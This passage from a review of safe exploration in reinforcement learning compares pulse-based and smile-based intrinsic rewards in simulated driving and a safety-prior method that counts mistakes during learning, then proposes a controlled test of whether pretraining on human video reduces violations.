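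A network learned to predict the height of the pulse wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the driver's view of the road. Its typical error on later parts of the drives was 0.115, or 0.21 less than random guessing. Low predictions, which indicate stress, went with tight turns and nearby walls. The learning agent then received

$$\hat r=\lambda r+(1-\lambda)\tilde r$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward for the task and $\tilde r$ is the predicted pulse height. Suppose that driving fast past a wall has a task reward of 0.9 and a predicted pulse of 0.2, while driving more slowly in the open has 0.6 and 0.8. With $\lambda=0.5$, the fast drive scores 0.55 and the slow one 0.70, so the agent has a reason to keep its distance before it has ever crashed.

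The researchers tried this on three tasks, which rewarded speed, distance travelled and reaching a goal. On all three, a suitable mix of the two rewards led to faster learning than either reward alone. The researchers also report fewer collisions during learning. The reinforcement learning results use a model of one driver, whose pulse was the hardest of the four to predict.

The drivers could crash only in a simulator, so collecting this data put no one in physical danger, unlike recording real accidents. But people may react less strongly to a simulated wall than to a real one. Pulse measurements also don't identify the cause of stress, so if a driver is anxious about getting lost, the network may learn that dead ends are dangerous.

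### Smiles and collisions in a simulated maze

Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, instead used smiles as a rough sign of the enjoyment that accompanies curiosity. Five drivers explored a simulated maze for an average of 11 minutes each while a webcam filmed their faces, and a network learned to predict their smiles from the view of the road.

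The researchers did not train a driving policy with this reward. They began with a policy cloned from a human driver, which gives each of five steering angles a score $f(x,a)$ for the current view $x$. They then added the predicted smile $h(x,a)$ for looking in that direction, and chose the angle with the highest total:

$$a=\arg\max_a\,\{f(x,a)+w\,h(x,a)\}$$

The weight $w$ was 6 for smiles. A comparison version added a pulse-based reward to the same cloned policy. Each version drove for 2,000 seconds, restarting from a random place after every collision.

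| Driving policy | Collisions | Average seconds before a collision | Average area covered per episode (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | 230 | 7.6 | 108 |
| Straight ahead | 206 | 8.3 | 115 |
| Imitation | 38 | 52.9 | 727 |
| Imitation with pulse signal | 23 | 87.6 | 953 |
| Imitation with smile signal | 27 | 79.8 | 1,059 |

Imitation alone prevented most collisions. Adding the smile signal reduced the remaining collisions by 29%, and adding the pulse signal reduced them by 39%. The policy with the pulse signal covered less ground per second than the others, while the one with the smile signal explored almost as fast as imitation alone.

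Zadok and colleagues list longer episodes and fewer collisions as separate benefits of smiles, but both come from the same measurement. Every episode ends at a collision, so dividing 2,000 seconds by the average episode length should give roughly the number of collisions. For plain imitation, this gives 38, the reported number, and the other rows agree to within about 15%.

The reductions could also be due to chance. If collisions are independent, the drop from 38 to 27 is about 1.4 standard errors and the drop from 38 to 23 is about 1.9. The researchers chose the weights by running the same experiment with different values and keeping the best, which favours the versions with an added signal. The policies did not change while they drove, so the test measures how safe a finished policy is, not how many accidents happen while an agent learns.

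### Counting accidents with and without human images

A more recent study, *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025), did count mistakes throughout learning. It first trained a safety policy in simulation for at least 2 million steps. A second policy then learned to reach different goals, and the safety policy took over whenever the estimated risk was too high. Mistakes included letting the pole fall, letting the drone tilt too far, and leaving the permitted area.

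No run had more than 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps of later learning on the cart and pole, or more than 7 in a million steps with the drone. Some runs had none. However, the protected agent succeeded only about 70% of the time on the cart and pole, compared with 98% for an agent that learned without protection, partly because the safety policy kept the cart away from goals near the edge.

The number of mistakes depended heavily on the prior. One of the four safety policies for the cart and pole had no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst had more than 25 in a run. All the mistakes on this task came after the safety policy took over, which means the switch came too late. But the prior contained no human data, and the safety policy had made its own mistakes in simulation.

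None of these experiments isolates what images or video of people contribute to safety during learning. McDuff and Kapoor come closest, but they tested a reward based on pulse readings as well as images. Zhang and colleagues counted violations in the SafeVLA experiments described earlier, but every version started from the same pretrained policy and visual encoder. The VIP experiments compared policies with and without human video on a real robot arm, but those policies learned from recordings rather than by practising.

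A direct test would train two agents on the same tasks, differing only in whether the encoder was pretrained on human video or started from random parameters, and count every violation from the first attempt. It would also have to report how quickly each agent learned. Suppose the agent without the prior has 20 violations per 1,000 attempts and needs 1,000 attempts to learn to open a drawer, while the agent with the prior has 30 per 1,000 but needs only 300. The prior then cuts the total from 20 to 9, even though violations are more frequent per attempt. Counting violations over a fixed number of attempts would favour an agent that never gets near the drawer.

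If violations are independent, such a test also needs about 150 of them in the group without the prior to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction. That is roughly four times as many as the plain imitation policy had in the maze. Researchers can collect that many light bumps on a real robot, but they would have to rely on simulation for cracked panels or injuries.
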